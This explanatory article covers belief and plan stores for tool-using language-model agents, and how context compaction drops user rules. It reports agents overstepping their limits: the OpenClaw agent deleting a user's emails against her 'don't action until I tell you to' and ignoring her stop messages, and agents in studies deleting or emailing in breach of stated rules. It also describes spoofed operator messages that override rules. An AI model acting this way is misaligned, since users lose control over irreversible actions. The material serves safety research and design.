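# Inspectable belief and plan stores for tool-using language-model agents

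## What is a belief or plan store?

A belief or plan store is a set of written records, kept outside the language model, of what an AI agent takes to be true, what its user wants done, which limits apply and which steps come next. An agent is a language model that code runs in a loop. The model requests a tool, such as a database search or a bank transfer, the code carries out the request, and the model receives the result and makes its next request. This code, called the harness, also stores the data and builds the prompt, which is the text the model receives on each call. The context window is the text the model can read when it produces its next output, and its length is limited.

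The simplest agents have no store and keep the whole history, or a summary of it, in the prompt. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers move work out of the model and into the code around it, calls this design monolithic context. It is easy to build and can work surprisingly well for short tasks. On longer tasks, the history no longer fits in the context window, the summaries become less accurate, and everything is lost when the session ends. A store keeps each piece of information that must last in its own entry, so that a person or a program can find, check and correct it.

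### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent pays supplier invoices for a small company. The finance manager writes to it, "Pay the approved invoices due in March, and ask me before any payment above $5,000." The harness sends the model this message and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a structured call that names the invoice-reading tool and invoice number 1041. The model never runs anything on its own, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The harness picks up the call and fetches the invoice, which is from Northgate Paper for $7,200 and due on 14 March. It then sends a second request containing the manager's message, the model's first output and the invoice data. The model responds with another call, perhaps to search the payment ledger. The loop continues until the model outputs something other than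 a tool call, usually its final answer.

The second request has to repeat the first because the model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history every time, and OpenAI's *conversation state* guide describes its own requests the same way. Providers can also store the conversation. Anthropic has a trial feature that lets a harness send only the new messages, and Anthropic deletes the stored conversation within an hour of its last use. Even when the provider keeps the copy, the model has only what somebody passes to it.

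So the model sees the $5,000 limit on its fortieth call only if the harness includes it in that call. The harness can also alter the history. Anthropic lets developers write earlier model turns themselves, and the model continues from those as it would from its own. When the history grows too long, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. If that summary leaves out the $5,000 limit, the agent may make the next large payment without asking anyone.

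### Where an agent's state can sit

The weights are numbers set during the model's training. They hold its general knowledge, such as what an invoice is, and in most agents they do not change during a run. Nobody can read them as statements. Zhou and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is spread over billions of parameters, which makes it hard to find out why a model behaved as it did. They add that changing a single fact takes retraining or special editing, at some risk to the model's other abilities. A few research systems do adjust a small set of weights while the agent works. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) object that these adjustments leave no record of where a change came from, and that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix as they would a row from a database.

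Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. The key-value cache in a serving system keeps some of them, the "keys" and "values" that the model's attention mechanism computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). A later call that begins with the same text can then skip processing it again, as *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) explains. This saves agents a lot of computation, because each prompt mostly repeats the one before. In the traces that *DualPath* (2026) reports, typically more than 95% of the context carried over between rounds.

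*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) classes this cache as performance state, which an operator may throw away, and separates it from the state on which correct behaviour depends. If the operator deletes the cache, the system recomputes it from the text. This takes time but loses no information, so the cache is not a separate memory. A person who opened it would find only numbers, several gigabytes of them in a long session.

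The context window is mostly ordinary text that whoever runs the harness can print and read, but there are exceptions. By default, OpenAI returns a reasoning model's intermediate reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness sends it back unread. OpenAI's compaction service also returns an item that the company describes as opaque and not meant for human interpretation. Even a fully legible window is a poor place to look something up. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Memory* that it mixes evidence about past states of the world with judgments the model made along the way, which makes it hard to tell which facts still hold. A sentence in the window also has no label for its source or authority unless someone adds one.

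An external store is kept in files or a database that the harness controls. It lasts beyond the end of a call and, if the developer wants, beyond the end of a session. An external store is not always readable. Some of the memory systems that Zhou and colleagues review save compressed numerical representations, which are no easier to read than a cache. The stores that matter for inspection are those that hold words and fields.

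All four of these places are part of the agent system. Whether invoice 1041 has been paid depends on the bank's books, which are outside that system, so an entry in the agent's store can be wrong about the payment.

### Five kinds of content

After a few turns, the invoice agent's store might look like this. The "event" numbers refer to a separate log.

| Entry | Kind | Content | Provenance | Status |
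|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Pay the approved supplier invoices due in March | Finance manager's message (event 1) | Open |
| C1 | Standing constraint | Ask the finance manager before any payment above $5,000 | Finance manager's message (event 1) | In force |
| B1 | Belief | Invoice 1041, Northgate Paper: $7,200, due 14 March | Invoice tool (event 2) | Current |
| B2 | Belief | Invoice 1042, Hale Couriers: $1,850, due 20 March | Invoice tool (event 3) | Current |
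| B3 | Belief | Northgate Paper's bank account ends in 3310 | Supplier register (event 4) | Current |
| B4 | Belief | Nobody has paid invoice 1041 yet | Inference from a ledger search with no match (event 5) | Current |
| P1 | Plan, serves G1 | (1) Pay 1042. (2) Ask the manager about 1041. (3) Pay 1041 if she agrees | Model output (event 6) | Step 1 done (event 7), step 2 next |

An entry's provenance is a record of which tool result, person or inference it came from, and when. The log holds the events in order, with their times. Event 5, for instance, is the exact ledger search and its empty result.

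The kinds differ in what can be wrong with an entry and who may change it. A belief can be false. If the Northgate invoice is actually for $2,700, B1 is wrong, and new evidence should change it. A goal is neither true nor false, and it ends when the agent fulfils it or the manager drops it. The standing constraint also comes from the manager, but the agent can never complete it. C1 limits every payment until she withdraws it. Software that stores both goals and constraints as "instructions" will have trouble telling them apart. The plan belongs to the agent, which can rewrite the steps as often as it likes, provided they serve G1 and stay within C1. No one may revise the log. If the ledger search used the wrong invoice number, B4 loses its support, but event 5 stays unchanged because the agent did make that search.

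Researchers working on agents with beliefs, desires and intentions made much the same distinctions long before language models, but current systems often ignore them. Ding and colleagues find that agents rarely sort their stored state by what it may be used for, so they handle a casual note the same way as a procedure with real side effects. In one failure they describe, a user's preference for fast checkout is stored and reinforced over many ordinary sessions, and the agent gradually comes to treat it as permission to skip the confirmation step on a purchase. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a note that the manager usually approves Northgate's bills. That note is a belief about her habits and may be true, but it does not change C1.

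### Inspectable and auditable

Every row of the table is inspectable, meaning that a person or program can read it now. An entry is auditable only if someone can also reconstruct later how it got its current content, on what grounds, and which actions relied on it.

Suppose an email that claims to come from Northgate gives a new bank account, ending in 8846, and the agent overwrites B3 with the new number. The row is as readable as before, but if the store keeps only current values, an accountant who opens it cannot tell that the number was different last week, or that the change was based only on an email. If the store also keeps the old version and the source of the new one, she sees the problem at once. By contrast, with only a complete transcript of four hundred tool calls, a patient reader may be able to reconstruct everything, but cannot quickly find out which account the agent would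 pay into today.

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) say an audit trail would have to connect a claim to the evidence for it, the intermediate states of the belief, the operation that changed it, and the cause of the change, such as a retrieved document, a tool output or a message from another agent. Ding and colleagues model a stored item with eight fields, including its content, the authority behind it, its scope and its provenance. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. By their count, 269 of the 435 works deal with retrieving stored state, 88 with auditing it, and 27 with rolling back the effects of a bad entry. An account number that receives $7,200 needs these safeguards, though Ding and colleagues accept that a good deal of agent state is disposable and does not.

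### In what sense a record is a belief

Li and colleagues use "belief" as an engineering term for a commitment, grounded in evidence, that a system stores, updates, queries and allows to influence what it does. They do not claim that language models have beliefs as people do. B3 qualifies because the harness keeps it, can change it and looks it up before a payment, whether or not the model "really believes" that the account ends in 3310. This definition is practical because it is still hard to tell from a model's internals whether the model holds a claim, repeats it or has made it up. Li and colleagues cite studies that detect truth-related signals in a model's activations even when its output is false, but these signals are not separate variables that anyone could look up.

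Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, has long urged caution with the word "belief". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, starts from the bare model, a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive, since the word is ordinarily tied to behaviour. For example, a person who wants to know whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look in, and then talk and act differently, but a simple chatbot cannot. His point is about when the word fits, not what models are, and he thinks it fits better with each ability a system gains to act on the world and find things out. An agent that searches a ledger before it pays has some of that ability. Li and colleagues' usage is compatible with this view as long as the belief belongs to the whole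 system of model, harness and store. The record can't be read as a report of what goes on inside the model, because an agent can have B3 in its store and still act on something else.

### The belief state in decision theory

"Belief" also has a mathematical sense, which is older and more exact. It comes from the partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decisions in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly, its actions may change that state, and its observations give only partial clues. Luo and colleagues take from this theory the definition

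$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

Here $t$ is the step number, $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $s_t$ is the actual state at step $t$. The history $h_t$ consists of every action and observation so far, and $P(\cdot \mid h_t)$ is a probability given that history. The belief state $b_t$ lists a probability for each possible state, and these probabilities add up to one.

For invoice 1041, take just two states, paid and unpaid. Suppose that one such invoice in ten turns out to have been paid already by a colleague, so the agent starts at 0.1 for "paid" and 0.9 for "unpaid". It searches the ledger and finds nothing. Suppose also that the ledger misses one payment in five because of posting delays, and never shows a payment that did not happen. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the general rule for the update is

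$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief for any change the action caused, and the first factor weights each state by the probability of the observation in that state. A search does not change whether someone has paid, so the sum leaves the old probabilities unchanged. "Paid" gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and "unpaid" gets 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Dividing both by their total of 0.92 gives about 0.02 and 0.98.

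An agent that could compute $b_t$ could discard the history and choose just as well. In technical terms, $b_t$ is a sufficient statistic for the decision, a result that Luo and colleagues cite from Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). Here the consequences of an action depend only on the present state and the action, so the past matters only for what it reveals about the present. If nobody can recover a double payment, the expected loss from paying invoice 1041 was $720 before the search (a tenth of $7,200) and about $157 after it. The decision would be the same whether the agent reached about 2% through one ledger search or ten emails to colleagues.

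The result covers only facts about the world. In the theory, the problem's definition specifies which outcomes are good and which actions are allowed, so $b_t$ does not include them. An agent with a perfect belief state but no record of C1 would pay the $7,200. Perhaps for this reason, the written record that Luo and colleagues design for their agent includes the task's goal and what the agent still has to learn and do, along with its estimate of the world.

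Nobody can compute $b_t$ in a real office. Forty invoices, each paid or unpaid, give more than a trillion combinations to track unless one assumes that the invoices are independent, and nobody knows figures like the one in five for posting delays. In practice, a store holds a few sentences, usually written by the model, and Luo and colleagues warn that such updates can contradict one another or go beyond the evidence. These sentences don't carry the guarantee that comes with $b_t$. B4, for example, reads "nobody has paid invoice 1041 yet" and leaves out the 2% chance that someone has.

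## What happens to instructions when the context is summarised?

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, after she had told it to wait for her approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started clearing the inbox anyway. Yue's messages telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and kill its processes.

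Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation from her posts on X. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. She wasn't certain that this was the full explanation. Before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which indexes Henry Chandonnet's report for Business Insider, also attributes the explanation to her. Compaction might explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after her new messages.

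Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence that the rule had survived summarisation, because the model could read the rule in her question. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", and Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, describes the mistake as moving from a toy inbox to the full one. But a test on a small inbox is unlikely to expose this failure however long it runs, since the harness does not need to compact a history that fits in the window.

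### When compaction starts and what the summariser must keep

The harness counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction when the count reaches a set share of the context window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as

$$\ell(H^t) \geq \alpha L_{\max}$$

where $\ell(H^t)$ is the length of the history after turn $t$, $L_{\max}$ is the model's context limit, and $\alpha$ is the share. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.8$, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. Most harnesses wait until the window is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Others start much earlier, and Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, cites reports of compaction at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

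The model that writes the summary is often the same one that runs the agent. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries of 100,000-token histories were a few hundred tokens long, on average 182 times shorter than the histories. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were about the same length, so a longer history loses a larger share of its content.

The summary is usually meant to let the agent continue its task. The default prompt in Anthropic's documentation covers anything that would help the model do so, such as the current state, the next steps and what it has learned, but doesn't mention the user's rules. OpenClaw's prompt, called Pi, has a heading for any constraints and preferences the user mentioned. If Yue's agent used this prompt, the summary had a place for her rule.

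### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's case. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails, mostly from a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron. They asked it to suggest which emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which also wrote the summaries using the Pi prompt. The emails totalled about 157,000 tokens and compaction started at 100,000, so the agent could not finish before compaction. After that, a scripted user sent only messages such as "Keep going." and never approved a deletion.

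The agent deleted nothing before its context was summarised. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). This is weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would give, because Wang and colleagues produced only 20 histories, each with one summary, and continued each one with five different phrases.

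In a second set of continuations, the first message after compaction repeated the rule. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote a statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight emails. Losing the rule was therefore the main cause of the deletions, but not the only one.

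### How often rules survive

The same researchers then measured how often a summary keeps a rule across many more cases. They wrote 15 rules, ranging from standing constraints like the invoice agent's C1 ("show me what you're about to do and wait") to milder preferences such as metric units. They inserted one rule at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, compacted the history, and had a second model judge whether a reader could still recover the rule from the summary. A human annotator checked 50 summaries and agreed with the judge on all of them.

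On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the rate varied widely. Two simple methods, keeping only the last five turns and filtering out less important tokens, preserved almost none. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the rules in histories of tool use, 20% in research sessions and none in ordinary chats. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues tested on longer histories, kept 88%, 98% and 7% respectively.

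The chat histories are an unusually hard case. Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer relevant. They also tested histories that had not been joined together. These came from software issues on GitHub, where they collected 126 rules that people had written for their own purposes, along with the records of coding agents that had worked under them. The best method kept 28.6% of these rules, so the artificial histories don't fully explain the low figures.

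Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive summarisation. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of rules from the first user message and 80% of rules from the last one. With the Anthropic prompt, calling the rule "an important constraint" raised the share kept from 9% to 22%. Repeating the rule also helped, though the benefit levelled off. Shorter histories made a large difference, and up to about 90% of rules survived when the history had only 10,000 tokens. However, a harness that compacts earlier may also have to compact more often, and it could lose the rule each time.

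Wang and colleagues also tested what the agent did next, using six rules whose observance they could judge from its free responses and tool calls:

| What the agent had in its context | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full history, with the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

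After compaction, the agent followed the rule only slightly more often than if it had never received it. Even with the full history (second row), it broke the rule about a quarter of the time, so a longer context window would not solve the problem by itself. The agent almost always complied when the rule came right before the request.

### Does losing the rule cause the violation?

Chen's study tests this link more directly. Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a series of routine tasks. The user then asks for something that would break the rule, and a program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

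No model broke the rule while it was in the context, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of episodes. This comparison used 189 episodes per condition. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so 59% of the time. When the models were never given a rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes.

Chen then had a language model judge which of the summaries from five of the models still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary included it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary omitted it. Some of these episodes come from runs with deliberate interference, but Chen also set up the comparison by hand. With GLM-5.1 as the agent, a summary without the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and the same summary with the rule put back led to none. This second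 comparison is better evidence that omitting the rule causes violations, since nothing else changed.

GLM-5.1 had seemed immune in the main test but broke the rule 60% of the time in this one, so its own summaries must have prevented violations earlier. Chen tested this by having one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the violation rate over 15 episodes per cell, on the five tasks with company rules.

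| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

All three agents, including GLM, mostly kept to the rules when GLM wrote the summaries and often broke them when either of the other two models did. The agent also matters once the rule is gone. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules a third of the time and DeepSeek nearly always, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. But if another model writes an agent's summaries, a developer can't judge the agent's safety by testing the acting model alone.

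### Which rules are most exposed

Compaction raised violations of company rules (such as sending reports only through a certain channel) by 50 percentage points and violations of general safety norms (such as not deleting a production database) by 6 points. The gap probably exists because models' training often leads them to refuse unsafe actions whether or not the context forbids them. A model would not learn from training that one small company wants to approve payments above $5,000. Violations of Chen's closest equivalent to that limit, a ban on purchases over $100, rose by 43 points. Safety tests that cover only generally dangerous actions would miss most of this effect.

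Where the rule is placed also matters. Many harnesses put the developer's instructions in a system message, a block of text at the start of every prompt that compaction leaves alone. When Chen put the rule there, compaction added no violations. The increase was 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. A system message would not have helped Yue, who gave her instruction in the middle of a conversation. The result for memory entries matters to anyone who builds a store, because compaction can remove the copy of C1 that the harness has put in the conversation. The harness then has to insert it again.

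The 30% figure depends on Chen's settings, which forced summaries to be very short. As Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. But the effect also appeared in ready-made software. With the official summarising component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek's model broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%. Chen also found that someone who can add text to what an agent reads can make a rule more likely to be lost.

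### Why task scores hardly change

Even when compaction loses this much, it may have little effect on how well some agents do their work. Salle and colleagues tested agents that run for hours on tasks such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse at the lowest threshold, scoring 0.38 on the paper task compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The study covers only a few tasks, with two runs for each setting, so it could have missed small differences.

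The rules fared much worse. In the program-rebuilding task, the first message forbids the agent to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original. After the first compaction, the summary was missing 0.92 of these three rules on average, and after the tenth it was missing 1.93, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so nothing restores a missing rule.

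Models also differed in how many rules they dropped per summary, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 0.51, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they probably make up most of the data in the averages for later compactions. Part of the rise from the first compaction to the tenth may therefore come from the changing mix of models.

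Salle and colleagues explain the contrast by where each kind of information exists. A coding agent's work is in files on disk. If a summary leaves out how far the agent has got, it can open the files and look. The rules exist only in the context, so the agent has nowhere to look them up. Nor does it need them in order to continue, only to continue correctly, and the benchmark score mostly measures whether it continues. The invoice agent is in the same position. It can search the payment ledger again to find out whether invoice 1041 is still unpaid, but the $5,000 limit is in a single message from the finance manager. (Whether a model can do without the text of its own plan is a separate matter.)

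Real conversations between programmers and coding agents show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions with at least one compaction and identified 269 requirements that users had stated before it. The next summary kept 81% of them. The largest category was features the users wanted built, and the summaries lost only 6% of these. They lost 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. These two categories are the fair comparison with Wang and colleagues' rules, and about 64% of them survived, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' study. The gap may come from better summarisers, or from real sessions having more connected histories than artificial ones. Losing more than a third of such instructions is still a serious problem, because they can include ones like "don't touch the live database".

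Salle and colleagues did not find that losing the rules led to cheating. The agents that cheated on the program task had started before the first compaction. An agent already breaking a rule may also have little reason to restate it in the summary, so the cheating could cause the loss. The evidence that lost rules lead to violations comes from Chen and from Wang and colleagues, who designed situations to test this.

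### Clearing old tool outputs instead

A harness can also shorten a history without having a model summarise it. Tool outputs, such as invoice text or search results, usually make up most of an agent's context. The harness can replace older outputs with a short placeholder marking the content as cleared, and keep the tool's name and arguments. The agent can still see that it read invoice 1041 and can fetch it again if necessary. The manager's message stays word for word because only tool outputs are replaced.

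Salle and colleagues tried a version that keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output, and scores on the paper task stayed close to those with summaries alone. They also describe an earlier study by Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025), in which placeholders matched summaries on software-repair tasks and cost less. Both methods in that study kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it.

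If a placeholder replaced a tool output, any rule in that output, such as one from a policy document the agent opened, would disappear too. The user's messages and the model's own text also keep accumulating, so a long enough session still fills the window. Salle and colleagues' version therefore falls back on summaries.

They also tested saving the complete history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. The file contains the lost rules, so a person can later check what a summary dropped, but an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to search for it.

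### Keeping the rules apart from the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser more firmly to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the Anthropic prompt that asks for every lasting constraint with its details. On the difficult chat histories, the share of rules that survived rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another, so most rules were still lost.

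Storing the rules separately from the summary works much better. In Wang and colleagues' design, a small language model checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that should last. It writes each one as a single sentence, with the words in the message that support it, and the harness adds the sentence to a list. The list is a small store of standing constraints with their provenance. The summariser never handles it, and the harness places the whole list after the summary at every compaction. The list held 90% to 95% of the rules in the three scenarios, and compliance in a multiple-choice test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra model needed at most 13 seconds to process a history with hundreds of user messages.

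Chen calls a similar method pinning. The harness keeps the exact text of each rule protected and reinserts it after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history.

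Both methods can miss rules. Wang and colleagues' list did worst on rules about actions, such as those against deletions or payments, missing about one in eight. The small model is instructed to record a rule only if it would clearly still apply after several turns and an unrelated question. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" might fail that test because it concerned one inbox. The small model also looks for rules only in the user's messages, so it would miss one in a policy document. Chen's method needs a rule that somebody can quote, so it excludes anything the user only implied.

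Rules can also change, but the description of Wang and colleagues' procedure, which adds new rules and skips duplicates, includes no step for removing old ones. If the finance manager raised her limit from $5,000 to $10,000, the list might contain both figures. Letting later messages change a pinned rule is also risky, because the agent has to tell real changes from false ones. When Chen's agents received a message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the rule, violations rose from zero to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule with its source reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that real changes have to reach the harness by a separate route that text in the conversation cannot imitate.

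Finally, an agent can have the rule in its context and still break it, as happened in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions. Chen's result of zero violations doesn't contradict this, because that test ends after a single decision. The inbox agent received the reminder once and then worked through hundreds of emails, with many chances to make a mistake and a user who kept telling it to go on. Its deletion tool also carried out every call without checking for approval. A gate is program code that checks a proposed action against the store before the harness carries it out. It could have held each deletion until the user agreed, whatever the summary contained.

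## Does the model keep a plan in mind once the text is gone?

An agent usually writes its plan near the start of a task, so the plan is among the first things deleted when a harness shortens the history. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, a deleted plan can affect the next action only if later messages repeat parts of it or the model works out a similar plan again from the goal and the latest results. Models also do badly when they must hold information in mind without writing it down. In the yes-or-no trials of *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025), they contradicted themselves about information that was not in the prompt. How much a model relies on the text of its plan, and what an agent loses without it, remain to be measured.

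### The same run with and without the plan

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, devised a test called replay pairing. They ran Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The test has four steps:

1. Before the agent's second action, the researchers ask it to list every physical action it will take, in order. The request and the plan stay in the history.
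2. The agent continues. Just before each action, the researchers record the model's hidden states, which are the activations in its layers at the end of the prompt.
3. They rebuild each prompt with the same observations and replies but without the request and the plan, and record the hidden states again. They discard the model's new output, so the two histories never diverge.
4. They measure the distance between the two sets of hidden states.

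The distance is

$$1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

where $h_A$ is the hidden state with the plan in the history and $h_B$ the one without it. It is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction and one when they are at right angles. Before the plan, the prompts are identical and the distance was practically zero. At the first action after the plan it averaged 0.453 over 80 tasks and 15 layers. At the second it was 0.110, a 4.1-fold fall. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar fall, from 0.382 to 0.068.

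The paper's first version, *Plans Don't Persist* (2026), took this as evidence that agents "do not carry plans forward as persistent state." The revised version rightly drops that claim, because by the second action both histories contain a reply that the agent wrote with the plan in view. If the invoice agent has just written "I'll pay 1042 and then ask about 1041", deleting its plan changes little, because that reply has the same content. The initial 0.453 is not purely an effect of the plan either, since one prompt is longer than the other. Mehta and Datta did not run a control that would separate these causes, such as replacing the plan with filler of the same length. A distance also shows only that two sets of numbers differ, not what either set represents.

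Reasoning models are harder to test because they often restate the plan in the thinking they write before each action, so the replay copies the plan back into the history that is supposed to lack it. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Mehta and Datta first removed earlier reasoning from the plan-free history only. The two histories then differed even before the agent had made a plan, so the editing was producing some of the distance. A fair control removes the reasoning from both histories, but they have only five such pairs and no longer have the program that collected them. They also excluded a 12.4-fold fall on a question-answering task because plan text had leaked into the plan-free history there too. In an exploratory run with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the distance grew over the task to about 0.13, so the pattern in the Llama models does not hold for every model.

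### What happens when the harness deletes the plan

In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta shortened the history and counted how often Llama-3.1-70B finished its household task. Each row covers 150 runs, five on each of 30 tasks.

| What stayed in the context | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System message and last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
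| The same, plus reminders of the plan when a detector fired | 24.7% |

The detector was a simple linear model that estimated from the hidden states how far the plan's effect had faded. On unseen tasks, its estimates were better than those based on step count alone. It triggered about six reminders per run, but they hardly helped.

Putting the plan back did not recover the 34.7-point loss, which the first version of the paper had attributed to evicting the plan. The harness had also deleted nearly everything else. A plan is probably of little use to an agent that no longer knows how far it has got. For example, the plan may include taking a mug from a cupboard but not list which cupboards the agent has already opened. The experiment did not test this explanation. The researchers also no longer have the task-level results needed to calculate error margins, so the small differences between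 the last three rows mean little. They recommend keeping the goal, the constraints, recent observations, important tool results and unfinished subgoals, not just the plan.

Putting a rule back into the context works, as Chen's pinning showed. A ban on emailing outsiders, for example, applies unchanged to any email, whatever the agent has done so far.

Another option is to let the agent set old material aside and retrieve it later. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, point out that a model cannot reliably tell from its prompt how large or old each part is, or how much room remains. Their harness gives the model a list of these figures and lets it move any block of text to a file, leaving a short summary and the file's path, and later read back the exact original. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long tasks, this raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 22.7% to 50.7%.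 Xu and colleagues found that the list provided a benefit beyond that of the archive and recovery tools, which may explain why their harness helped when Salle and colleagues' saved history file had not.

### Rules that fade while the text is still there

Agents can also stop following text that is still in their context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested twelve models in a simulated debugging session. Early on, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a report, and a program checked it against the rules. The sessions never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows.

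Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban fell from 60% to 10%, while Gemma 4 31B broke no rule at any conversation length. An operator who checked only for the incident number would have missed the failures by Mistral and Qwen.

Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade and requirements last is broader than the results support. Only four models have results for each rule, and most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral Large 3 also broke the ban on code blocks more often in longer sessions, but it obeyed the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of reports at every length. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag even at turn 5. Gamage also acknowledges that once a model has used a bullet point, it has an example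 in its own text to copy. Nobody has yet shown that a rule such as "never reveal API keys" fades at the same rate.

In these sessions, the amount of text predicted violations but the number of turns did not. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for tasks made of many dependent steps. If each step succeeds with probability $r$, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability of about $r^H$, so 95% reliability per step gives only 44% over 16 steps. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain in which each tool call reveals the next link. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four links, but only 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen. In other tasks, such as keeping track of account balances, success fell faster when Mittal shortened the history but kept the number of steps the same. The two studies measure different abilities, so a shorter history might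 help an agent remember a formatting rule but harm a calculation that depends on its earlier work.

### Goals and opinions that drift

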